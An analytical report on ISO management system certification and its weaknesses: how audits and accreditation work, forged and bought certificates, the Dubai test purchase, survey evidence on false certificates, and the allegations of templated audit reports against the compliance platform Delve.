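# Certificate mills and weak accreditation in ISO management system certification, and what they mean for AI audits

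## How management system certification works

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to control some part of its work, such as the quality of its products or the security of its data. In certification, an outside organisation, usually a private company, audits the system and issues a certificate if the system meets a published standard. The best-known standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. ISO 14001 covers environmental impact, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI.

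### The parties

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization in Geneva, writes standards but does not certify anyone. It does not permit the use of its logo in connection with certification. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" is using the phrase loosely, because its certificate comes from another organization and states that its management system meets an ISO standard. The belief that ISO issues certificates is common enough that ISO corrects it on its help page *How to become a certification body*.

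An outside certification body, usually a private company, audits the client's management system, issues the certificate under its own name and logo, and is responsible for it. It is not supposed to build the systems it audits. DQS, an established certification body, states that it does not design or implement its clients' systems, and that this independence gives a certificate its value.

Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies follow international rules, chiefly the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. They review each certification body's files and send assessors to watch some of its audits. Most countries have one main national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ENAC in Spain. An accredited certificate is one that a certification body issues within the scope of its accreditation.

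A buyer in Japan may still not know whether the accreditation body in Spain is any good. Accreditation bodies address this with a recognition arrangement, under which they evaluate one another and accept one another's accreditations. The slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere" appears in UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for management systems until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026. That day, IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced its successor, Global ACI, which also took over the work of ILAC, the IAF's counterpart for laboratories. ENAC traces the merger to a decision in October 2019 and counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members.

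The IAF's name will probably stay in use for years. Business Standard's *Infomaze Elite achieves ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification with consulting support from PopularCert* (2026), a paid press release dated 31 October 2026, announced a certificate from "a reputed certification body" with accreditation from a body "approved by the IAF", ten months after the IAF had shut. ISO's page on certification names Global ACI as the new authority but still suggests reporting false claims of accreditation to the IAF Secretariat.

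### One company's three years

Suppose a company of 40 people machines brass fittings for heating systems, and its largest customer asks for ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lays down the steps that follow. The managers spend some months writing down how they take orders, buy metal, inspect parts and handle complaints. Then they apply to a certification body, giving the headcount, the site and the scope they want, meaning the activities, sites and products that the certificate will cover. From this the certification body works out how many days of auditing the job needs and whether it has an auditor who knows the trade. Denise Robitaille's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (IAF, 2017) gives the example of someone with a background only in healthcare, who isn't competent to assess a chemical plant.

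In Stage 1, the auditor mostly reads documents to find out whether a full audit is worth holding yet. The auditor also checks that the company has carried out an internal audit and a management review, a meeting where the people in charge go over the system's results. Here the auditor notices that the proposed scope includes design, although the company only makes parts to its customers' drawings, and asks the managers to resolve this before the full audit.

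Stage 2 follows on site some weeks later, and the auditor checks only a sample of the company's work. The auditor picks a handful of orders from the last quarter and follows each one from quotation to dispatch, asks a machinist what happens to a part that fails inspection, and looks up the calibration record of the gauge on the bench. The auditor records a nonconformity wherever practice falls short of the standard. A single gauge three weeks overdue for calibration would normally count as minor, and the company can still be certified if it has an acceptable plan to correct it. If nobody had calibrated anything for years, the nonconformity would probably be major, and the certification body would have to verify the correction before certifying the company.

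The auditor recommends whether to grant the certificate, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit reviews the file and decides.

If the certification decision is made on 1 June 2027, the certificate runs for three years from that date. An auditor has to return for a surveillance audit within twelve months, and again in 2029. These audits are shorter than the first and need not cover the whole system. A recertification audit in the spring of 2030 reviews the whole system again, and if it goes well, a new three-year cycle begins. During a cycle, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements.

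Published certificates follow the same cycle. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from OCA Instituto de Certificación (2025). The renewal audit took six days in late September and early October 2025, OCA issued the certificate on 27 October, and the new cycle runs from 16 December 2025 to 16 December 2028. A different certification body issued INCIBE's first certificate in 2009, which shows that clients can change certifiers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification to the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in November 2024 and completed its first annual surveillance audit in November 2025, with no findings.

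New editions of a standard can appear partway through this cycle. ISO (2026) launched a revised ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI (2026) published the rules for moving to it. Certificate holders have three years to move, and according to DNV, another certification body, certificates to the 2015 edition cease to be valid after 30 September 2029. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the revision in *ISO 9001:2026* as mainly editorial improvements and clarifications that keep the core framework of 2015. Nearly all the research on ISO 9001 concerns the 2015 edition or earlier ones, and there seems to be little reason to think that the new text by itself makes those findings obsolete.

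### What the standards require, and what the auditor does not test

ISO 9001 requires a company to work out what its customers and the law expect of its products, to plan and control its work so that it meets those expectations consistently, and to check the results and correct what goes wrong. ISO (2026) calls the requirements "generic" in the scope text of the final draft and intends them for any organisation, whatever its type, size or product. The same clauses therefore apply to the fittings company and to a hospital, so none can specify how much pressure a fitting should withstand.

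ISO 14001 requires an organisation to identify how its activities affect the environment and which environmental laws apply to it, and then to choose its own objectives and monitor its progress. SGS, a large certification body, lists resource use and waste among the subjects the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess the risks to its information and put controls in place to address them. These are risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that Nemko, also a certification body, names in its summary of the standard. The organisation records its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and gives reasons for leaving out others from the standard's reference list.

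Audits against all three standards examine the management system, and only indirectly the thing the buyer probably cares about. At the fittings company, the auditor checks that someone pressure-tests the parts as the procedure requires, but does not take a fitting to a laboratory. An ISO 14001 auditor reads the emissions records but does not measure emissions at the chimney, and the standard itself sets no emission limit. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor may well ask for the report of the last penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) but does not carry one out.

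Certificates tend to be quite exact about what they certify. TÜV SÜD (2025) certified that DIN, the German standards institute, "has established and applies" an information security management system for the development, operation and support of its digital platforms for managing standards, and that an audit proved that the system fulfils the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The certificate does not claim that the platforms are secure, and it does not cover anything DIN does outside that scope.

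There is a decent argument for certifying the management system rather than the product. A laboratory test of one fitting is evidence about that fitting, or at best its batch, while a system that people follow affects every fitting the company will make next year. But the argument holds only if workers on the shop floor use the documented system, so the certificate is only as reliable as the auditor's evidence that they do.

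### Accreditation is optional

In most countries, the law does not require certification bodies to be accredited. A certification body can issue ISO 9001 certificates even if no accreditation body has ever assessed it. ISO recommends that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, but lets them decide whether to have anyone verify that they do.

Official advice differs in tone on certification bodies that decline accreditation. ISO tells companies choosing a certifier to check for accreditation, but adds that "non-accreditation does not necessarily mean the certification body is not reputable". Robitaille, writing for the IAF, was much harsher, calling unaccredited certificates "of questionable value" and saying that the more discerning customers recognise them as wallpaper. The IAF was the accreditation bodies' own association, so it had an interest in saying so. But Robitaille also grants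 that some auditors at unaccredited certification bodies may do good audits, which brings the two positions closer. A buyer has no ready way of telling which auditors those are, and can rely only on the certification body's word.

Insisting that a certificate be "accredited" does not solve the problem either. UKAS's technical bulletin *Validating Management System Certificates* (2021) warns purchasers that there is no general restriction on who can become an accreditation body. By UKAS's account, a serious accreditation body is one that its peers have evaluated and admitted to the recognition arrangement. Accreditation bodies join for particular standards, so one recognised for quality management may not be recognised for medical devices.

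ISO offers little help to a buyer who suspects a problem with a certificate. It refers complaints to the certification body that issued it. If that fails, ISO offers to help the parties communicate, but it accepts no liability and does not guarantee a resolution.

### How many certificates there are

The usual source for the size of the trade is the annual ISO Survey. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports 1,611,729 valid certificates to ISO 9001 at the end of 2025, covering about 2.4 million sites, and 739,390 to ISO 14001, covering about 1.2 million. There were more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards in the survey, but the number of organisations is lower because one with certificates to two standards counts twice. ISO/IEC 27001 has far fewer certificates. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises the survey for 2024, reports 96,709, covering 179,877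 sites.

The survey counts only certificates from certification bodies accredited by a signatory of the recognition arrangement, so it leaves out the unaccredited part of the market and does not estimate its size. Year-on-year changes can also reflect who took part in the survey rather than how many certificates exist. UNI's *L'indagine ISO sulle certificazioni* explains that certification bodies supplied their data for the 2021 edition voluntarily, and that participation varied. Two years later the count for ISO 14001 fell by 43 per cent, from 529,853 to 300,410. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025) notes that China's accreditation body did not take part that year, so the fall does not mean that hundreds of thousands of companies gave up on environmental management.

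### Why buyers rely on certificates

In certain industries, laws or contracts require certification. Elsewhere, rules can encourage it indirectly. ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, classes ISO 14001 as a voluntary instrument in *Number of UNI-EN-ISO 14001 certificates*, but also notes that the procurement code requires public bodies at every level to include minimum environmental criteria in their tenders. Companies that sell to these bodies therefore have a reason to get certified even though no law requires it.

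The more basic reason is that the buyer cannot see how the supplier works. The heating company that buys brass fittings can measure the thread on delivery, but it cannot tell whether the machinist skipped the pressure test or whether anyone tracks which batch of metal went into which part. It could send its own inspector, as large manufacturers sometimes do, but a company with several hundred suppliers cannot visit them all, and a supplier with several hundred customers would not want the visits. One audit whose result everybody accepts is far cheaper. ISO markets its standard to small firms on this basis, telling them that as they grow, customers and supply chains will want confidence that they can deliver consistently.

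Buyers rely most on certificates when they know little about the supplier. UKAS wrote its bulletin after the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when purchasers were looking overseas for protective equipment, often from vendors they knew nothing about, and UKAS was seeing more counterfeit certificates. It advised purchasers to confirm that the accreditation body belongs to the recognition arrangement for the standard in question, then to confirm that the certification body's accreditation covers that standard, and then to ask the certification body whether the certificate is real. A purchaser can do all this from a desk, but the audit report, which records what the auditor saw, normally stays between the certification body and its client.

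## Forged, bought and empty certificates

The checks that UKAS recommends will catch most forged certificates. They are much less useful when a real certification body issued the certificate without an audit, or when an auditor reviewed procedures that nobody at the company follows. People in the trade call all three kinds of certificate "fake", and they disagree about how common fakes are partly because they mean different things by the word.

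### Four kinds of fake

*Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) is the most careful attempt to classify these certificates. It identifies four types, based on interviews with people working with Chinese suppliers.

A *counterfeit* is a copy of a real certificate on which someone has changed the company's name and often the registration number. The company using it may have forged it or paid someone else for it, sometimes without knowing it was forged.

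An *unaccredited* certificate comes from a certification body that has no accreditation. At worst, that body is what one interviewee called "just a man with a printer", who sells certificates to anyone willing to pay and often skips the audit. The certificate may still carry an impressive accreditation logo, because the same person also owns an accreditation mill, a body that sells accreditation without real assessment. Quality Magazine's *The Hazards of False Accreditation* (2008) had already warned of such common ownership and of certifiers whose names closely resemble those of respected ones.

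Some accredited certification bodies issue certificates *on paperwork alone*. The company submits a quality handbook and some general procedures, perhaps copied from another firm, that don't describe how it does its own work. In extreme cases it submits no documents and gets the certificate the next day.

The fourth type is *implemented but not in use*. A consultant writes a fuller system to fit the company, but the staff ignore it. Before each surveillance audit, somebody makes up the records the auditor will ask to see. At the brass fittings company, that might mean filling in a year of calibration entries in one afternoon. Researchers use the term "decoupling" more generally for cases where a company has a certified system on paper but doesn't follow it in daily work.

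A buyer can detect some bad certificates with a phone call. A certification body will normally disown a counterfeit, and an accreditation body will disown a certifier it never assessed. But a call will not help if the certificate rests on paperwork alone, or on a system nobody uses, because the certification body will correctly confirm that it is valid. A call may not be reliable even for counterfeits, since the IAF (2022) acknowledged that accredited certification bodies, or individuals at accreditation bodies, are sometimes complicit in large counterfeiting schemes.

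Not everyone agrees that the second type belongs on the list. Two of the international consultants in the China study said that an unaccredited certificate is not necessarily fake, because accreditation is not mandatory. Ramaley, who worked on the IAF's rules for certifying medical device makers, makes a similar distinction in the comments under *The Beginning of the End for Fake ISO 13485 Certificates* (Ramaley, 2013). Ramaley says that a fake carries marks that nobody earned, whereas other certificates are genuine but come from outside any "structure of credibility". The reader who had asked for the explanation replied that they had understood "fakes" to mean unaccredited certificates.

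The minority who don't call unaccredited certificates fake seem right. A certification body that sends a competent auditor and issues a certificate in its own name, without claiming accreditation, hasn't deceived anyone, even if buyers can't rely on the certificate. Estimates of the number of "fake" certificates therefore depend heavily on whether they include unaccredited ones.

### The interviews in China

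Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral chose China because it had nearly 300,000 ISO 9001 certificates at the end of 2015, far more than any other country, and because people in the trade had long been suspicious of them. Between September 2014 and January 2016 they held 40 in-depth interviews with senior quality managers, consultants and auditors. They recruited interviewees partly by snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others, and stopped when further interviews added little.

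Close to 90% of the interviewees described the audits as lax. One said a company needed the handbook and the procedures to pass, but whether anyone asked for the working instructions depended on the audit team. About 70% said an audit to maintain or renew a certificate might not include a visit to the company, especially if the original certificate had been issued on paperwork alone. About the same share thought counterfeits were not the main problem, because a real certificate was so easy to get that a factory might as well pay a little more for one. The researchers concluded that certificates issued on paperwork alone were probably the most common type.

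Some interviewees mentioned a price of about 6,000 euros for a certificate, and one had received an offer at that price. Another, a manager, said that a supplier's ISO 9001 or ISO 14001 certificate "means nothing" because the supplier could buy one for the same amount.

Most interviewees said that a company could get certified in about three months or less, and a few sources mentioned certifiers offering it in 7 to 10 days. The average in the research literature is 12 to 18 months. Speed alone is weak evidence, because a well-run company may only need to write down what it already does. A senior consultant described a case that is harder to explain. The consultant had sat on the advisory board of a certification body that opened an office in China, and within a few weeks the new office sent some 700 certificates to the American office for approval. Even at two days an audit, 700 audits in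 four working weeks would keep 70 auditors busy. The American office decided that the certificates were fake, closed the Chinese office and reported it.

The percentages are shares of 40 people, so "close to 90%" means that about 36 people complained of lax audits. It doesn't measure the share of audits in China that were lax. Snowball sampling adds bias, because someone who distrusts certificates will probably suggest a colleague who distrusts them too. Many of the interviewees were foreign consultants and auditors, who may see an unusually large number of doubtful suppliers, and some presumably competed with the cheap certifiers they were describing.

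I think the interviews do show that these practices existed and that people in several different jobs had encountered them. There is also some support from outside the study. According to Quality Magazine, an investigation that followed allegations in 2002 found that some certification bodies in China had signed contracts guaranteeing that the client would pass its first audit.

A much larger survey had more favorable results. In 2015 UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, reported that 75% of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral attribute this to respondents giving the answer expected of them, especially as China's accreditation body had promoted the survey. Their explanation is reasonable, since a company is unlikely to criticize a certificate it holds. But even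 if the survey is discounted, 40 interviews can't establish how widespread the problem is.

The study is weakest as a comparison between countries, because it has no equivalent group of interviewees outside China. The interviewees partly blamed a Chinese tolerance of counterfeiting, but several said the same things happen in Europe and North America. The study also lists scandals in Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United States, and an Indian firm that advertised ISO 9001 certification within 10 working days. So fake certificates are not unique to China, but it remains unknown whether they are more common there.

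### The Dubai purchase

Two journalists from XPRESS, a Dubai newspaper, tested whether certificates are for sale by trying to buy one, and published the result in February 2017. According to Gulf News, they posed as directors of VDH, an electrical firm. VDH had once been a real company, but its office had been shut for months and its owners were on the run, wanted for cheating traders out of millions of dirhams.

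The journalists went to the Bureau of Assessment Services, a certification body accredited by the Dubai Accreditation Centre. They gave it a copy of VDH's trade licence, an email address, a phone number and Dh4,000 (about US$1,090) in cash. Less than 36 hours later they had an ISO 9001:2015 certificate. The staff handed it over at a small ceremony in their office and posed for photographs.

The certificate came with a 13-page report of an audit that never happened. According to the report, auditors had assessed VDH at its premises in September 2016, weeks before the journalists first made contact. They had supposedly interviewed people, watched the work, sampled records from several departments and found "overall conformance" with the standard. An executive at a large competitor told the paper that genuine certification would have cost around Dh30,000 and taken months.

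The same salesman offered a food safety certificate for Dh5,000, but said the journalists would first have to get food added to VDH's licence because Dubai's regulations were strict. He seemed unconcerned about whether the company had a kitchen.

The Dubai Accreditation Centre investigated after the story appeared and withdrew the Bureau's accreditation on 9 May 2017. An official said the Bureau would have to immediately withdraw the certificates it had issued. Nobody knew exactly how many there were, but Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* cites estimates of well over 1,500 and calls all the certificates worthless. The newspaper could not get a comment from the Bureau. Some of the Bureau's clients may well have had working systems and believed their audits were genuine.

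Before the story came out, a suspicious buyer would have struggled to catch this. The Bureau was on the accreditation centre's list and really had issued the certificate. The audit report would only have reassured a buyer who got hold of it.

Still, this was one purchase from one certifier, and the paper does not explain how it chose that one. It also reported, without giving its method, that nearly a third of the 39 accredited certification bodies in the United Arab Emirates would issue a certificate to just about anyone. The only supporting evidence in the story is a phone call in which a second company offered a certificate in three days for Dh5,000.

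The Dubai purchase appears to be the only published test purchase of an ISO certificate, although local newspapers elsewhere may have tried something similar. No researcher seems to have repeated it, which is a little surprising. Approaching, say, 100 certifiers picked at random from the accreditation bodies' lists would cost far less than most surveys and would at least show how many are willing to sell.

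### How common false certificates are

Nobody seems to have measured the share of ISO 9001 certificates that are false. The available evidence consists of a handful of guesses, one large count and a programme of factory visits.

In the China study, an auditor who inspected suppliers for American clients guessed that 50% of certificates were fake, and a consultant guessed 75%. The second figure covers every certificate that breaks the IAF's rules or the standards for certifiers and accreditation bodies, so it probably includes many that are merely unaccredited. In Dubai, the XPRESS story put the share of certificates issued without due process at around 40%. An anonymous insider called this conservative and claimed to have personally issued close to 700 dubious certificates, worth about Dh16 million. That is nearly Dh23,000 each, almost six times what the journalists paid, which casts doubt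 on the insider's figures.

*IAF CertSearch Team Identifies 20,000 Fake or Fraudulent ISO QMS Certs* (Ramaley, 2023) reports a count by the team that runs CertSearch, the IAF's certificate database. The database lists only valid certificates. Nigel Johnston, who developed it, explained in reply to a reader that users write in about certificates they cannot find, and that the team identifies false claims from these enquiries and from further research. The total includes companies that were once certified and still say they are. Dividing it by the 1.6 million ISO 9001 certificates in the ISO Survey would not give a meaningful rate of fraud, because the team could count only the cases that came to its attention.

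UNIDO's *Good Practices* describes the best evidence available, which comes from a series of projects with ISO and the IAF between 2009 and 2015. Assessors spent a day at each of more than 1,600 certified organisations in 14 countries. They rated how much confidence they had in various parts of the system, but did not repeat the audits. Neither the certification body nor the accreditation body saw the results, because companies would not have agreed to take part otherwise.

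In 2012, UNIDO, jointly with ISO and the IAF, published the results of visits to certified organisations in developing economies in South and South-East Asia. The assessors found no reason to doubt the management system, or rated it higher than that, at 92% of the organisations visited. They had little or no confidence in the system at the other 8%, which UNIDO estimated would represent more than 5,000 organisations across the region. They gave low marks to the certification process more often, in 14% of cases.

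Only 46% of the organisations contacted agreed to a visit. Some certification bodies would not supply lists of their clients, so the project had to find companies through trade associations and marketing material. UNIDO says this must have made the results look better than a random sample would have. By a rough calculation, the share of contacted companies with a poor system would be about 4% if every company that refused had a sound one, and about 58% if they all had poor ones. Neither extreme is believable, since many companies were surely just busy, but the true share could be far from the 8% found in the visits.

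There is also some doubt about how much a one-day visit can detect. Suppliers that customers had rated as bad did score worse than those rated as good, but the comparison covered 33 good suppliers and only 8 bad ones. A low score does not mean that a certificate is false, because the company may have had a proper audit two years earlier and let its practices slip since.

In UNIDO's *ISO 9001 Relevance and Impact in Brazil* (2016), 7% of the purchasers who still audited suppliers themselves said they had found problems serious enough to call a supplier's certificate into question. The figure counts purchasers rather than certificates, so a purchaser with 200 certified suppliers would be included after finding one questionable certificate. UNIDO also cautions that all the participants took part willingly.

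All these visits concerned ISO 9001. There seems to be no measured rate of false certificates for ISO 14001 or ISO/IEC 27001, and no comparable programme of visits. The manager who said that an ISO 14001 certificate meant nothing was giving an opinion about one country. The other standards may have similar problems, because the same kinds of company certify to them under the same rules, but this is an inference.

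### What a certificate tells a buyer

We can work out how much false certificates would matter to a buyer, even without a measured rate. The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose a buyer is choosing among 1,000 suppliers, and 600 of them have a quality system that works. Before seeing any certificates, the buyer should be 60% confident that a given supplier has a working system. Now suppose all the suppliers apply for certification, and certifiers pass 90% of those with a working system and 10% of the rest. That makes 540 deserved certificates and 40 undeserved ones. Of the 580 certified suppliers, 540 have a working system, so the buyer should be about 93% confident in a supplier with a certificate.

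Then a certificate mill opens, and 80% of the suppliers without a working system get certificates. There are now 320 undeserved certificates alongside the same 540 deserved ones, so a certificate raises the buyer's confidence that a supplier has a working system to only about 63%.

| Situation | Deserved certificates | Undeserved certificates | Buyer's confidence in a certified supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
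| No certificates | – | – | 60% |
| Honest certifiers | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| A mill is open | 540 | 320 | 63% |
| A mill is open, and the buyer's checks expose half the undeserved certificates | 540 | 160 | 77% |

The good suppliers did nothing differently and their auditors were as strict as before, but their certificates lost nearly all their value because the buyer could not tell them from the mill's. The lack of a certificate also became less informative. With honest certifiers, only 14% of uncertified suppliers had a working system, so a buyer could safely pass them over. Once the mill opened, the figure was 43%, and a buyer who insisted on a certificate turned away many decent suppliers.

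The last row assumes that half of the undeserved certificates are counterfeit or come from unaccredited mills, and that the buyer checks every certificate and rejects those. Confidence rises but stays well below 93%, because the other 160 undeserved certificates came from accredited certifiers and will pass any check made from a desk.

Such checks are easier now than when the researchers did their interviews in China and people complained that there was no central register. ISO now directs buyers to CertSearch, where they can look up certificates singly or in bulk. It also sends alerts when a certificate's status changes, according to Johnston's *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (2025). But a missing entry does not prove that a certificate is forged. Ramaley describes uploading as mandatory under IAF rules, while Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS,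 disagrees in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*. If a certificate is missing, the buyer still has to ask the certification body.

Several of the managers interviewed in China had stopped relying on certificates and audited every supplier themselves, with the same thoroughness whether or not it was certified. This is sensible if a certificate raises a buyer's confidence only from 60% to 63%, but it means the supplier pays for one audit and the buyer pays for another.

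## Template documents, consultants and compliance platforms

Even a certificate issued on paperwork alone requires a company to have the documents. Few small companies write all of their own, and many buy them from a consultant or a compliance platform, a software service that supplies policies, collects evidence and often arranges for an auditor.

### From document set to certificate

Suppose a software company with 30 employees wants to sell to a bank, and the bank asks for ISO/IEC 27001 certification. The company hires a consultant, who sends a folder of perhaps 40 documents. The folder contains policies on passwords, backups and laptops, a list of risks with scores already filled in, a draft Statement of Applicability, and forms for the records the standard requires, such as staff training, the internal audit and the management review. The consultant sent the previous client the same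 folder with a different company name at the top of each file.

Someone at the company, quite possibly an engineer with other work to do, types the company's name into the template documents, and the managers approve them. On a compliance platform, approving a policy may take one click. The platform may also connect to the company's cloud accounts and read their settings. Where it can't connect, staff supply screenshots instead.

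The auditor then goes through the standard clause by clause. One clause requires a security policy, and the folder has one, signed and dated. Another requires a risk assessment, and the folder has that too, with scores and a named owner for each risk. The auditor should then ask how people actually work, but in a hurried audit may check only the records. The consultant wrote the documents from the clauses, so they will nearly always match, and the auditor learns very little about the company by confirming that they do.

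Using templates is not wrong in itself. The standard's requirements are the same for everyone, so sensible password policies will look alike, and a small company gains nothing by paying someone to word its own. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) concedes that platforms speed up evidence collection and can make an audit affordable for smaller businesses, even though KPMG sells more thorough audits and has a commercial interest in promoting them.

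A policy is a commitment, so a company can make a borrowed one true by starting to follow it. A record describes something that happened on a particular date, and later effort can't make it true if the thing never happened. A template can be a blank form for meeting minutes with a suggested agenda, but finished minutes of a meeting that nobody held become a false record as soon as somebody signs them.

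A template list of ten common risks is a reasonable prompt for discussion, but a company that accepts all ten without discussing them has not assessed its risks. Template policies can also include claims about what the company already does. If managers approve a policy stating that all company laptops are centrally managed when they aren't, they have approved a false statement, even if they intend to buy the management software next year.

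Evidence that a platform collects automatically is better than a form, but it still has gaps. KPMG gives the example of a tool that confirms encryption is switched on for the databases it monitors. Somebody still has to check whether it monitors all the organization's databases. KPMG also warns against the "test of one", where an auditor looks at a single security alert and concludes that the alerting system works. The alert proves that the system exists, but not that anyone dealt with the other alerts that year.

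### Why the documents stay in the folder

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China to learn why some follow the standard (substantive implementation) and others only appear to (symbolic implementation). The difference depended largely on whether a firm's customers cared about the standard and monitored the firm, and on whether the firm expected customers to punish lapses. On this account, decoupling is a business decision, and firms spend on the system roughly according to what their customers will notice.

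The survey relied on the firms' own answers, and managers have a reason to overstate how well their systems work. If they did, the survey understates symbolic implementation. A more serious doubt is about cause and effect, because demanding customers may choose suppliers that were already better.

Olivier Boiral's *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003) sorted interviewees in certified organisations into quality enthusiasts, dissidents and "ceremonial integrators", who went along with the system for the sake of appearances. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Boiral's case studies of nine organisations in Canada, described similar behaviour around the environmental standard, with a display of conformity for outsiders that was only loosely connected to daily work. Nine cases can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that decoupling can develop in an ordinary company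 with a genuine audit, even without a crooked consultant or lax national oversight.

Templates make that drift easier. A company that writes its own procedures at least has to find out what its staff do, a step it can skip if it buys a set of templates.

### The Delve allegations

The best-documented recent dispute over templates concerns Delve, an American compliance platform founded in 2023. Delve went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. It advertised that AI could get a company compliant in days rather than months. In March 2026, DeepDelver accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (*Delve*, 2026). DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked at one of those customers and compared notes with users at several others.

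Most of the allegations concern SOC 2, which lies outside the ISO chain. A SOC 2 report is an attestation, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls under the rules of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Oversight comes from peer review, in which accountants review samples of one another's work, rather than from ISO accreditation bodies. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. A customer who obtains a Type II report can therefore read what the auditor claims to have done, but a customer who holds a supplier's ISO certificate usually cannot.

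#### What the customer bought

According to DeepDelver, Delve asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $13,000 during the sales call. When Delve learned that the customer was considering a competitor, it cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. If Delve had spent the whole $6,000 on the penetration test, it would have paid $30 an hour and had nothing left for either audit. DeepDelver alleges that the test never took place and that Delve told the customer an automated vulnerability scan was enough.

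The platform then presented forms that Delve had already filled in. The customer could accept ten default risks, responses to three imagined security incidents, and minutes of a board meeting. The minutes covered topics from revenue to succession planning and left blanks for the action items and the date of the next meeting. DeepDelver's company accepted the minutes, although its board had never held a real meeting. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve itself marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them.

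The company spent about four hours on all this, plus two hours for each employee. When it later did the work properly, it needed more than 200 hours.

The admission about the minutes is one of the more credible parts of the account because it reflects badly on the people making it, although anonymity makes it less risky to admit. What happened next also fits Christmann and Taylor's findings rather well. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never opened the SOC 2 report. Others asked for the penetration test report or the latest risk assessment, and the company had nothing honest to send. It started doing the work properly only then, but could not finish in time and lost several deals.

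#### The leaked reports

In late December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver later analysed the 575 files, which were 81 forms for ISO/IEC 27001 and 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type II.

| What DeepDelver looked for | Documents searched | Matches |
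|---|---|---|
| The same sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" | 494 SOC 2 reports | 493 |
| The same grammatical mistake | 494 SOC 2 reports | 492 |
| The same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing | 259 Type II reports | 259 |
| The same list of 51 controls | 322 public "trust pages" | 321 |

Delve hosted the trust pages, on which customers advertised their security. DeepDelver's company could publish its page, with every control marked as in place, before doing any work.

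The 494 files cover fewer than 494 customers, because some were evidently trial runs, with strings like "sdf" in place of a company name, and at least one customer appears more than once. Shared wording alone is not strong evidence of misconduct, because an accounting firm that audits many small software companies will reuse a good deal of text.

Two other findings are harder to explain. Some drafts already included the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company, a network diagram or a signature. The auditor cannot have tested a system that nobody had yet described. According to DeepDelver, every Type II report also recorded that the company had lost no customers during the period, so the auditor could not test whether it deletes a departing customer's data. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers, the chance that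 all 259 would lose none is about 1 in 600,000, or about 1 in 29,000 if duplicates reduce the number to 200 separate companies.

One report described the company's own systems in detail instead of using the standard text, but its tests and conclusions were the same as those in the other reports.

The leak reveals much less about ISO/IEC 27001. The 81 files are forms, not audit reports, so they can't show what the certification body's auditors did. DeepDelver's case about ISO/IEC 27001 rests on the platform's lack of a proper register of information assets and on an enquiry to Delve's preferred certification body. By DeepDelver's account, one of the certification body's directors offered ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 together for under $2,000. The price is suspicious, but it isn't evidence about any particular audit.

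#### Delve's defence

Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that customers can choose their auditors, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

Writing the conclusions in advance was bad practice, but the final report could still be sound if an auditor received Delve's draft, ran the tests and corrected whatever was wrong. DeepDelver says the drafts and the published reports had the same text, apart from the audit firm's digital signature. The post gives examples from two customers and asserts the same of the rest. The auditors' working papers would show whether anyone ran the tests, but none seem to have become public. Development Corporate, a business blog,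 reports that the main audit firm has denied any affiliation with Delve.

The distinction helps less with the board minutes. If a company's board never met, the unedited text was a false record, whatever Delve intended. Delve is right that a template can be a starting point, and a board that met and edited the text to match did nothing wrong.

The company's later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and acknowledged that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve offered its active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network, and promised to make it "unambiguously clear" that its templates were only starting points. It also halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows", which implies that such automation existed, but not that it wrote the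 auditors' conclusions.

The same statement accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context. Delve believes that an attacker bought its product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. This may be true, and it would be a reason to distrust DeepDelver's selection of screenshots, but it wouldn't mean that the leaked reports are fake. After the leak, Delve's chief executive told customers in an email, which DeepDelver reproduces, that the exposed spreadsheet contained links to draft audit reports.

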